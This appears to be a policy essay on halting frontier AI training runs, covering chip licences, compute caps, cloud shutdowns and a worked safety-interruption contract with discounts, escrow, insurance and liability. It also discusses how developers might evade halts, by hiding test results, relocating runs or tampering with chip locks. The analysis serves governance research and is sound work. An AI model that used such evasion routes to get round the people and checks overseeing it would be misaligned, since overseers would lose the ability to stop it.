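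How quickly a refusal stops a run depends on when the chips' licences expire. If every chip received a week's budget at once, the run could continue for up to a week. If the licences of 16,384 chips instead expired at even intervals over the week, one would expire about every 37 seconds, and a synchronous run would stall almost immediately. The developer could restart with the chips that still had licences, but it would lose about a seventh of the original cluster each day. Shorter licences would stop a run faster, but lost or late licences could then halt harmless runs more often. In either case, the developer would know how much of its budget was left, so it could save a checkpoint in time.

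Computation caps would limit the total computation used to train a model. A secure processor beside each chip would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. Adding up the receipts from the start of training would give the model's total, and the processors would halt the run when it reached the limit. This could catch a developer that moved a checkpoint between clusters, provided both had the processors. But the hardware doesn't exist yet, and simpler caps that count each chip's work separately would be easier to evade.

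### Developers that own their machines

A developer that owns its machines has no cloud company to cut it off. Heim and colleagues would treat such a developer as its own cloud provider, with the same duties, so it couldn't escape the rules by calling the work internal. But the company would then be checking itself and would have a strong incentive to file false reports. Close partners such as Microsoft and OpenAI, or Amazon and Anthropic, might have a similar incentive to cover for each other.

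Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and licences that a dishonest provider could lose. These would make cheating riskier, but the developer would still control the shutdown. SB 1047 had the same limitation, because although its duties applied to developers regardless of who owned the machines, only a court could have forced a developer to stop.

The Pause Button would work better here, because the controls are in the chip and apply to whoever owns it. But the owner has the chips in its own building and could refuse a firmware update or try to break the lock, so Al Ramiah and colleagues would add inspections and chips that disable themselves if someone tampers with them.

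### Moving the run elsewhere

A developer cut off by one cloud company could take its checkpoint to another. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies share information while protecting customers' privacy, and that they monitor each customer's rate of computation as well as the total. A developer that trained for a month with each of three companies might stay below the limit on total computation at all of them, but the companies would still detect it from its rate of use.

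It is harder to prevent developers from moving abroad. Some governments might welcome those that wanted to avoid the rules, much as Ireland has attracted companies with low taxes. Heim and colleagues consider a "club" in which the United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that enforced the same rules. They warn that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the members stayed ahead in chipmaking.

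Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose using export controls and a global register of who holds each advanced chip. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had moved to a prohibited country, but this refusal would have no effect on chips made outside the system. Their main precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which 191 states have joined, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Chips are also harder to track than nuclear material, because factories make millions a year and most have ordinary uses.

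The threat of relocation matters most for long halts. A developer facing a two-week halt would probably wait, since finding tens of thousands of GPUs close together in another country could easily take longer. If the halt might last a year, moving would be much more attractive.

### Penalties without compensation

Heim and colleagues describe licences, fines and appeals, but no payment to a developer if the authorities halt its run. Under the Pause Button, the owner of an unlicensed chip would also bear the cost of leaving it idle. Making a developer bear the loss may be fair if it broke the rules, but a developer that followed them and produced a dangerous model by accident would lose just as much, so it would have a strong reason to hide its test results or fight the order.

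Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss rewards, but not compensation for a halted developer's losses. They cite a 1933 American law that used subsidies and penalties to get farmers to grow less, and suggest a similar mix to get chipmakers to limit production. They also point to the COVID-19 vaccine programme of 2020, in which the US government tied funding to milestones, and say governments could offer AI companies funding, regulatory cooperation or access to critical infrastructure. Access to infrastructure may be the most persuasive of these, since data centre owners seemed to want a faster grid connection more than cheaper power.

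## A training contract with a safety interruption clause, worked through

Courts, regulators and chip licences could in principle stop a training run, but none of the laws or proposals would compensate the developer for its loss. A contract could compensate developers that accept safety interruptions by giving them a discount on computing. Nobody appears to have published such a contract or a method for setting the discount.

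The nearest work is *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which presents an economic model of a race between AI developers. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt them all. Jensen and colleagues suggest future research on a computing discount for developers that commit to a certain level of safety.

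Their results are a warning against making computing cheaper without conditions. If a developer doubles what it spends on both performance and safety, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

2<sup>α − θβ</sup>

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the odds fall by 16%. A discount could therefore make training more dangerous if the developer spent the savings on a bigger model. A modest subsidy to one developer can also lead its rivals to cut corners on safety, but a very large one improves safety because the rivals can no longer compete. Jensen and colleagues checked these patterns numerically but did not prove them, and nobody knows the real value of θ. Even so, a safety clause makes training safer overall only if it removes more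 danger than the discount adds.

### The break-even discount

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 GPUs for 90 days at $3 an hour each. The total bill, B, is $129.6 million, and the daily charge, c, is $1.44 million. An outside evaluator may halt the run on grounds set out in the contract. The provider keeps the GPUs ready during a halt, so the developer keeps paying the daily charge. The developer also pays for extra days at the end to finish its training.

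Large developers already rent on similar terms. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

If p is the chance of a halt, T its average length in days and v the delay cost per day, then

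break-even discount = p × T × (c + v) ÷ B

For a 14-day halt, this gives:

| Assumed delay cost, v | Discount if p is 10% | Discount if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| $10 million a day | 12% | 1.2% |
| $50 million a day | 56% | 5.6% |
| $100 million a day | 110% | 11% |

At a discount of 110%, the provider would have to lend the GPUs for free and pay the developer another $12 million. A 12% discount would be less unusual, since Nebius, which rents out GPUs, has advertised about 27% off for customers who commit to 512 GPUs for 90 days.

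The formula uses the average length of a halt, which rare long halts can dominate. If nine halts in ten last a week and the tenth lasts 11 weeks, the average is 14 days. A developer that couldn't survive an 11-week halt would want a larger discount than the formula gives.

The formula also assumes that the run always resumes. Suppose one halt in ten ended the run for good after 60 days of training. With p at 10%, the developer would have a 1% chance of losing $86 million of finished work, which would add 0.7 percentage points to the discount. The income lost because the model never reached customers would increase the discount further.

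### What a day of delay costs

The values of v in the table are assumptions, and no developer seems to have published an estimate. Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus gives some idea of the scale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

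So newer models brought in about $146 million a day. Losing one would cost Anthropic much less than that, because many customers would keep using the older model and the computing needed to serve them is expensive. If a new model raised revenue by 20% and half of the increase was profit, each day of delay would cost about $18 million. It could cost more if customers left for a rival and didn't come back. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned investors about delayed revenue and falling behind competitors.

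But a company of Anthropic's size uses far more than 20,000 GPUs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) says Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. That is $102 million a day, about 70 times the charge in the example.

This matters because B is 90 times c, so the discount depends only on the ratio of v to c:

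break-even discount = p × (T ÷ 90) × (1 + v ÷ c)

Suppose a developer trained on half of that SpaceXAI capacity, at $51 million a day, and each day of delay cost it $73 million. At a 10% chance of a 14-day halt, it would break even at a discount of 3.8%, or about $174 million off its bill. The discounts of 56% and 110% apply to a developer whose very large earnings depend on a fairly small cluster.

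### Who would pay for the discount

Discounts spread the cost of halts over many runs without reducing it. Suppose 100 developers sign the example contract and v is $10 million. Each needs a discount worth $16 million, for a total of $1.6 billion. About ten of their runs will stop, so the discounts come to about $160 million per halt. A halt costs one developer the same amount, 14 × ($1.44 million + $10 million).

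The real price per halt would be higher because some of the money would pay for halts that would have happened anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026 without a discount. If developers would have made half of the halts voluntarily, each additional halt would cost $320 million.

The **provider** can't afford much of this. A 12% discount would take nearly all the profit of the indebted provider in the earlier example. A provider has some interest in stopping a model that might use its machines to attack other companies, but most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers.

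An **insurer** could pay for the halt in return for a premium. The premium would have to average at least $16 million per run, so the developer's only gain would be replacing a rare large loss with a regular small one. That could be valuable to a start-up. Anthropic could absorb $160 million itself, since it had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

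A company that insures the developer against lawsuits has a better reason to contribute, because the clause reduces the claims it can expect to pay. Fire insurers charge less for buildings with sprinklers for the same reason. But current policies are too small for the saving to cover the discount. If a policy pays at most $50 million and the clause removes a 10% chance of a full claim, the insurer saves $5 million per run on average, less than a third of the discount.

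The state is the most natural payer, because the public gets most of the benefit. If one halt in 50 prevented a disaster costing $10 billion, each halt would be worth $200 million on average, more than the $160 million it costs. Taxpayers might still object to compensating companies as rich as Anthropic for stopping something dangerous.

**Rivals** gain customers when a developer stops training, so part of the developer's delay cost is their profit. They also share the damage if the developer's model causes a scandal. In principle, all the developers could pay into a fund that compensates whichever one has to stop. If their risks were equal, each would pay $16 million per run, which is the insurance premium without the insurer's costs. But each would be funding its competitors' losses and would want a say in when they stopped.

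### Developers who know their own risk

A developer probably knows more than the payer about how likely its run is to go wrong. Suppose half the developers have a 1% chance of a halt and the other half a 19% chance. The average is still 10%, so the payer offers everyone 12%. With v at $10 million, the safer developers accept because they need only 1.2%, while the riskier ones need 23.5% and decline.

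The payer now spends $1.6 billion on 100 safe runs to get one halt, ten times the cost in the earlier calculation. The runs that most need the clause go ahead without it. Offering everyone 23.5% would attract both groups but would cost $304 million per halt. Jensen and colleagues foresaw that developers might conceal their preferences, but left how much harm this does to later work.

Insurers have the same problem with customers who know they are bad risks. A blog post by LawAI describes their responses, which include thorough checks on new customers, safety standards as a condition of cover, and lower premiums for safer practices. The checks and standards would also work for a training contract, but pricing by risk would not. Riskier developers need larger discounts, so a payer that matched the discount to each developer's risk would reward developers for being riskier.

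It is better to pay the developer after a halt. If the developer receives $160 million when its run stops, both groups can sign, and the payer spends that amount on each halt. Discounts and later compensation aren't equivalent here, as Chen and colleagues found them to be, because the evaluator deliberately picks out dangerous runs and a small developer would mind a $160 million loss very much.

Another way is to put the clause in every large training contract, so that developers can't get the machines without accepting it. That removes the selection problem and most of the need for a discount.

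### Weaker care once someone covers the loss

Compensating the developer after a halt weakens its incentive to prevent one. Suppose the developer would lose $160 million if its run stopped, and could spend $5 million on better sandboxes and tests to cut the chance of a halt from 10% to 5%. This would reduce the expected loss by $8 million, so the developer would make the investment if it bore the whole loss, but not if someone else covered it. An advance discount preserves the incentive because the developer gets the discount whether or not the run stops, and still bears the full loss if it does.

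Insurers call this weakening of care moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists their usual defences against it, including making the customer pay part of each loss, monitoring its behaviour and refusing claims after gross negligence.

A training contract could sensibly compensate the developer for the idle machines but not for the delay. In the example, the developer would receive $20 million for a two-week halt and bear the other $140 million itself. It would still do the $5 million of safety work, because that saves it $7 million on average. The payment would depend on the computing charge, which is on the invoice, so the parties would not have to argue over v, which only the developer knows and would have every reason to exaggerate.

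But a developer can also lower its chance of a halt by hiding bad test results, and a $140 million loss makes that tempting. The contract would have to give the evaluator direct access to the tests and the logs, and the developer should lose its compensation if it conceals anything.

### Refusing the halt or moving the run

By the time the evaluator orders a halt, the developer has already received most of the discount, saving up to $16 million, and would lose $160 million by complying. If the only penalty for refusing is repaying the discount, the developer will do that and keep training. To deter refusal, the clawback has to be about ten times the discount.

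The parties could secure the larger sum through escrow. The developer would deposit $160 million with a neutral third party before training and lose the deposit if it refused to halt. Borrowing that much for 90 days at 8.5% a year, roughly the yield that thezvi gives for Anthropic's junior debt, would cost $3.4 million, or 2.6% of the bill. Any interest earned on the deposit would reduce that cost.

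The deposit has to match a loss that the evaluator can't observe. If v is really $50 million, a two-week halt costs the developer $720 million, and it would rather lose its $160 million deposit. Even if v is $10 million, the developer would be better off forfeiting the deposit once it expected the halt to last more than another 14 days. The contract could require further deposits during a long halt, but a developer about to refuse might not pay them.

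The forfeiture may also be hard to enforce. American courts can decline to enforce an agreed sum out of proportion to the other party's loss, and a cloud provider loses almost nothing when its customer keeps training. The forfeiture would be easier to defend if a public body were a party to the contract, since that body could cite the danger to the public.

The provider can stop the run even if the developer is unwilling, by switching off the machines, but the developer might then restart elsewhere. Suppose the halt comes halfway through the run, and the developer could find another 20,000 GPUs and move in four days. Renting them for the remaining 45 days would cost $65 million and the four lost days another $40 million, so moving would cost $105 million, compared with $160 million for waiting.

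Finding that many GPUs in four days would usually be hard, but the largest developers already have several suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion each with Google and Amazon, and about $45 billion with Microsoft, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The developer should therefore lose its deposit if training resumes on anyone's machines. The contract needs both the provider's switch and the deposit, because the switch can stop training only on the provider's own machines, while the deposit discourages the developer from resuming it elsewhere.

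### Who decides, and on what evidence

A provider shouldn't decide alone whether to halt training, because it may have a financial interest in the outcome. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic as well as supplying its computing, as Yeni Şafak notes, so they would lose money from a delay. SpaceXAI might have the opposite bias, because a halt at Anthropic would help its competing model, Grok 5. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training Grok 5 at one of the two sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic.

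*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that stopping an AI system takes a technical means of stopping it, someone with the authority to use it, and rules on what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm it examines, nobody stopped the system. Among incidents where a stop was possible but absent, those involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked a technical means of stopping, while those involving informational, economic or societal harm mostly lacked someone with the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents, so the proportions are rough. A training contract can give someone the authority to stop a run, but someone also has to test that the stop works.

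Beckman and colleagues, writing about urgent computing, wanted emergency forecasts tested regularly, like a fire drill, with a public record of when each last worked. The same practice would be useful for a safety stop. With v at $10 million, a one-hour practice halt in the example would cost $60,000 in computing and about $417,000 in delay. A few of these per run would be cheap compared with discovering during an emergency that the stop doesn't work.

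Perez also surveyed 40 AI laws and other governance instruments. Seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart. A US Commerce Department order shows why those details matter. On 12 June 2026, the department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic disputed that the danger justified the order. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method.

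The order concerned finished models, but a training halt could easily have the same result. The contract should therefore specify which tests and scores trigger a halt, and what the developer must show to resume training.

### Terms that reduce the loss

Each part of the formula corresponds to a contract term that could lower the discount a developer needs. The table starts from a 10% chance of a 14-day halt and a delay cost of $10 million a day, which give a discount of 12.4%.

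| Term | What changes | New break-even discount |
|---|---|---|
| The provider waives charges during a halt | c falls to zero | 10.8% |
| Decision deadlines and priority to resume halve the average halt | T falls to 7 days | 6.2% |
| A second test prevents some false alarms | p falls to 7% | 8.7% |
| All three | c, T and p | 3.8% |

**Waived charges** help little because the delay costs much more. The provider could recover part of the waived rent by renting the GPUs to spot customers. Renting out half of them at $1 an hour each would earn $240,000 a day, a sixth of the amount waived. The customer may have to pay for the waiver in advance through a higher price, as with Mithril's larger pause credits.

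**Deadlines** are more valuable. The evaluator might have three days to explain what it found and another four to judge each fix that the developer submits. Deciding what happens if it misses a deadline is harder. If training resumes automatically, a dangerous run could restart because the evaluator was slow, but if the halt continues, missing the deadline has no consequence. A compromise would keep the run stopped but make whoever funds the evaluator pay the idle charges from then on. That would put pressure on the evaluator without making public safety depend on its meeting the deadline. The developer also needs its GPUs back at once when the halt ends, so the provider should rent them in the meantime only to tenants it can remove at short notice. This protects the developer better than putting it first in a queue.

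**Clearer triggers** should reduce false alarms without missing real dangers. Suppose false alarms account for 4 percentage points of the 10% chance of a halt. A quick second test that catches three-quarters of them cuts p to 7%. Requiring stronger evidence before any halt would also lower p, and might look just as good in the formula, but it would let some dangerous runs continue.

A final option is **reciprocal halts**, in which rivals stop too. This would cut v, since much of the cost of delay comes from losing ground to competitors. But each developer would also have to stop for other companies' problems. Suppose stopping together cuts v from $10 million to $2 million, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of triggering a halt:

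| Developers in the agreement | Chance that at least one triggers a halt | Break-even discount for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 19% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 27% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 15.2% |

With five members, each developer would be worse off than if it stopped alone. The agreement would work better if it required rivals to stop only when the danger was likely to affect their own runs, as with a flaw in software they all use.

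Developers nevertheless say they want rivals to be bound too. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. Even the campaign group PauseAI (2024) says nobody can expect companies to give up their competitive advantage through a long pause unless others join. These statements are about long, general slowdowns, in which a company would lose much more ground to rivals than in a two-week halt.

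### Competition law

Competition law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers might pause together after a worrying test result, calls such pauses promising but names this as an obstacle. It describes four versions. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all use the same auditor, and all pause if any developer's model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

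An agreement among the developers, with or without a shared auditor, carries the most legal risk, and a safety motive may not protect it in court. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it believed low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A halt after a failed safety test is narrower and shorter than a standing ban on price competition, so a court might treat it more leniently, but relying on that would be risky for developers.

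Separate contracts are safer, because each provider could decide for itself to include a safety clause and each developer would be responsible only for its own run. But this loses the reduction in v, because rivals would keep training. A developer could also announce that it will stop if others do, as OpenAI did when it matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators, but the closer such announcements come to a bargain, the less protection separate contracts give.

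A law requiring everyone to stop would largely remove the problem, since the developers would be obeying the state and not each other. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with US regulation and extend it to other countries later. Until then, American developers would still worry about foreign rivals.

### Insurance as a reason to comply

A discount can encourage a developer to sign the contract. Liability insurance could also give it a reason to obey a halt, if refusing meant losing the cover.

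The threat of losing insurance depends on how much cover a developer has, and at present developers can't buy much. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to a limit of $50 million. If the developer had a 10% chance of a claim that large, losing the policy would cost it $5 million on average. At the same odds, it would need more than $1.6 billion of cover for that loss to exceed the $160 million cost of a halt. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He would benefit from a bigger market, but Anthropic takes a similar view. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes its prospectus as saying that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry,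 could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Ordinary business insurance is also narrowing. In January 2026, the body that drafts standard wording for American insurers released its first exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The main form, CG 40 47, removes cover for injuries, property damage and advertising claims that AI causes. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar wording will spread to policies for directors and professional advisers.

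Cyber insurers, by contrast, now confirm that they cover some AI losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a policy for $5 million might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Such policies also tend to be written for intrusions, so they may not pay when a company's own AI agent does the damage with valid passwords. Some specialist policies cover a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for its declared purpose, which would probably exclude a model still in training.

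*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compared 26 insurance products with 55 threats and found the same split between new AI policies and wider exclusions. It says the new problem for insurers is that many businesses depend on a few large models. An executive at the broker Aon made the same point, saying the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims from an error by a single AI provider.

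Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks the government should require the main developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout favours a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and would not let a developer meet the requirement through its own captive insurer. Suppose five developers would share a $10 billion loss equally, and one of them refuses a halt, raising the chance of that loss by 3 percentage points. The other four's combined expected loss rises by $240 million, so they have good reason to insist on the halt. But they would also gain customers from a needless halt, so an independent evaluator should still make the decision.

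### Lawsuits, customers, licences and chips

Even without insurance, liability can deter a developer from refusing to halt. If ignoring a written warning added 2 percentage points to the chance of an $8 billion judgment, the expected cost would be $160 million, the same as the cost of halting. The warning would also be useful evidence for anyone who later sued. But a developer worth only $2 billion can't lose more than $2 billion, so its expected cost would be only $40 million and it would keep training. Trout calls such companies judgment-proof. Liability is therefore a much weaker deterrent for a start-up that has staked everything on one model than for a developer with a lot to lose.

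Large customers could add to the pressure by buying only from developers that accept the clause. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 21% of its revenue in the third quarter. On the $16.8 billion figure, that averages roughly $700 million each, far more than any discount in the example. A government could do the same through procurement if it were willing to go without the best model for a while. However, customers who want the newest models quickly may not insist on a clause that delays them. The US government has had some success with requests alone. Perez says that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request, under protest, when the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements.

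A training licence would be stronger, because a developer that refused a halt could lose the right to train at all. But the AI executive order President Trump signed that same month says its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new ones. Licences, like statutory halts, would probably need an act of Congress.

Suppliers can offer earlier access to scarce chips in return for signing the clause, and this needs no new law. If signing got a developer its 20,000 GPUs a month earlier, and each day was worth $10 million, the developer would gain about $300 million. The clause costs it $16 million on average and $160 million if the halt happens, so it would come out ahead even after a halt. As with a faster grid connection, the developer gets the benefit at the start and may then try to escape the obligation. A supplier can limit this risk by delivering the machines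 in stages and withholding later deliveries if the developer refuses to stop.

Some suppliers already have a form of this leverage. Either side can cancel Anthropic's SpaceXAI agreements with 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027. The notice period is too long to stop a dangerous run, but a developer that expected to lose $3.1 billion of computing a month would think hard before defying a halt. A supplier that is also a competitor could use the same right to threaten to leave for reasons unrelated to safety, so a safety clause should limit the right to cases where the independent evaluator has confirmed that the developer refused to halt.
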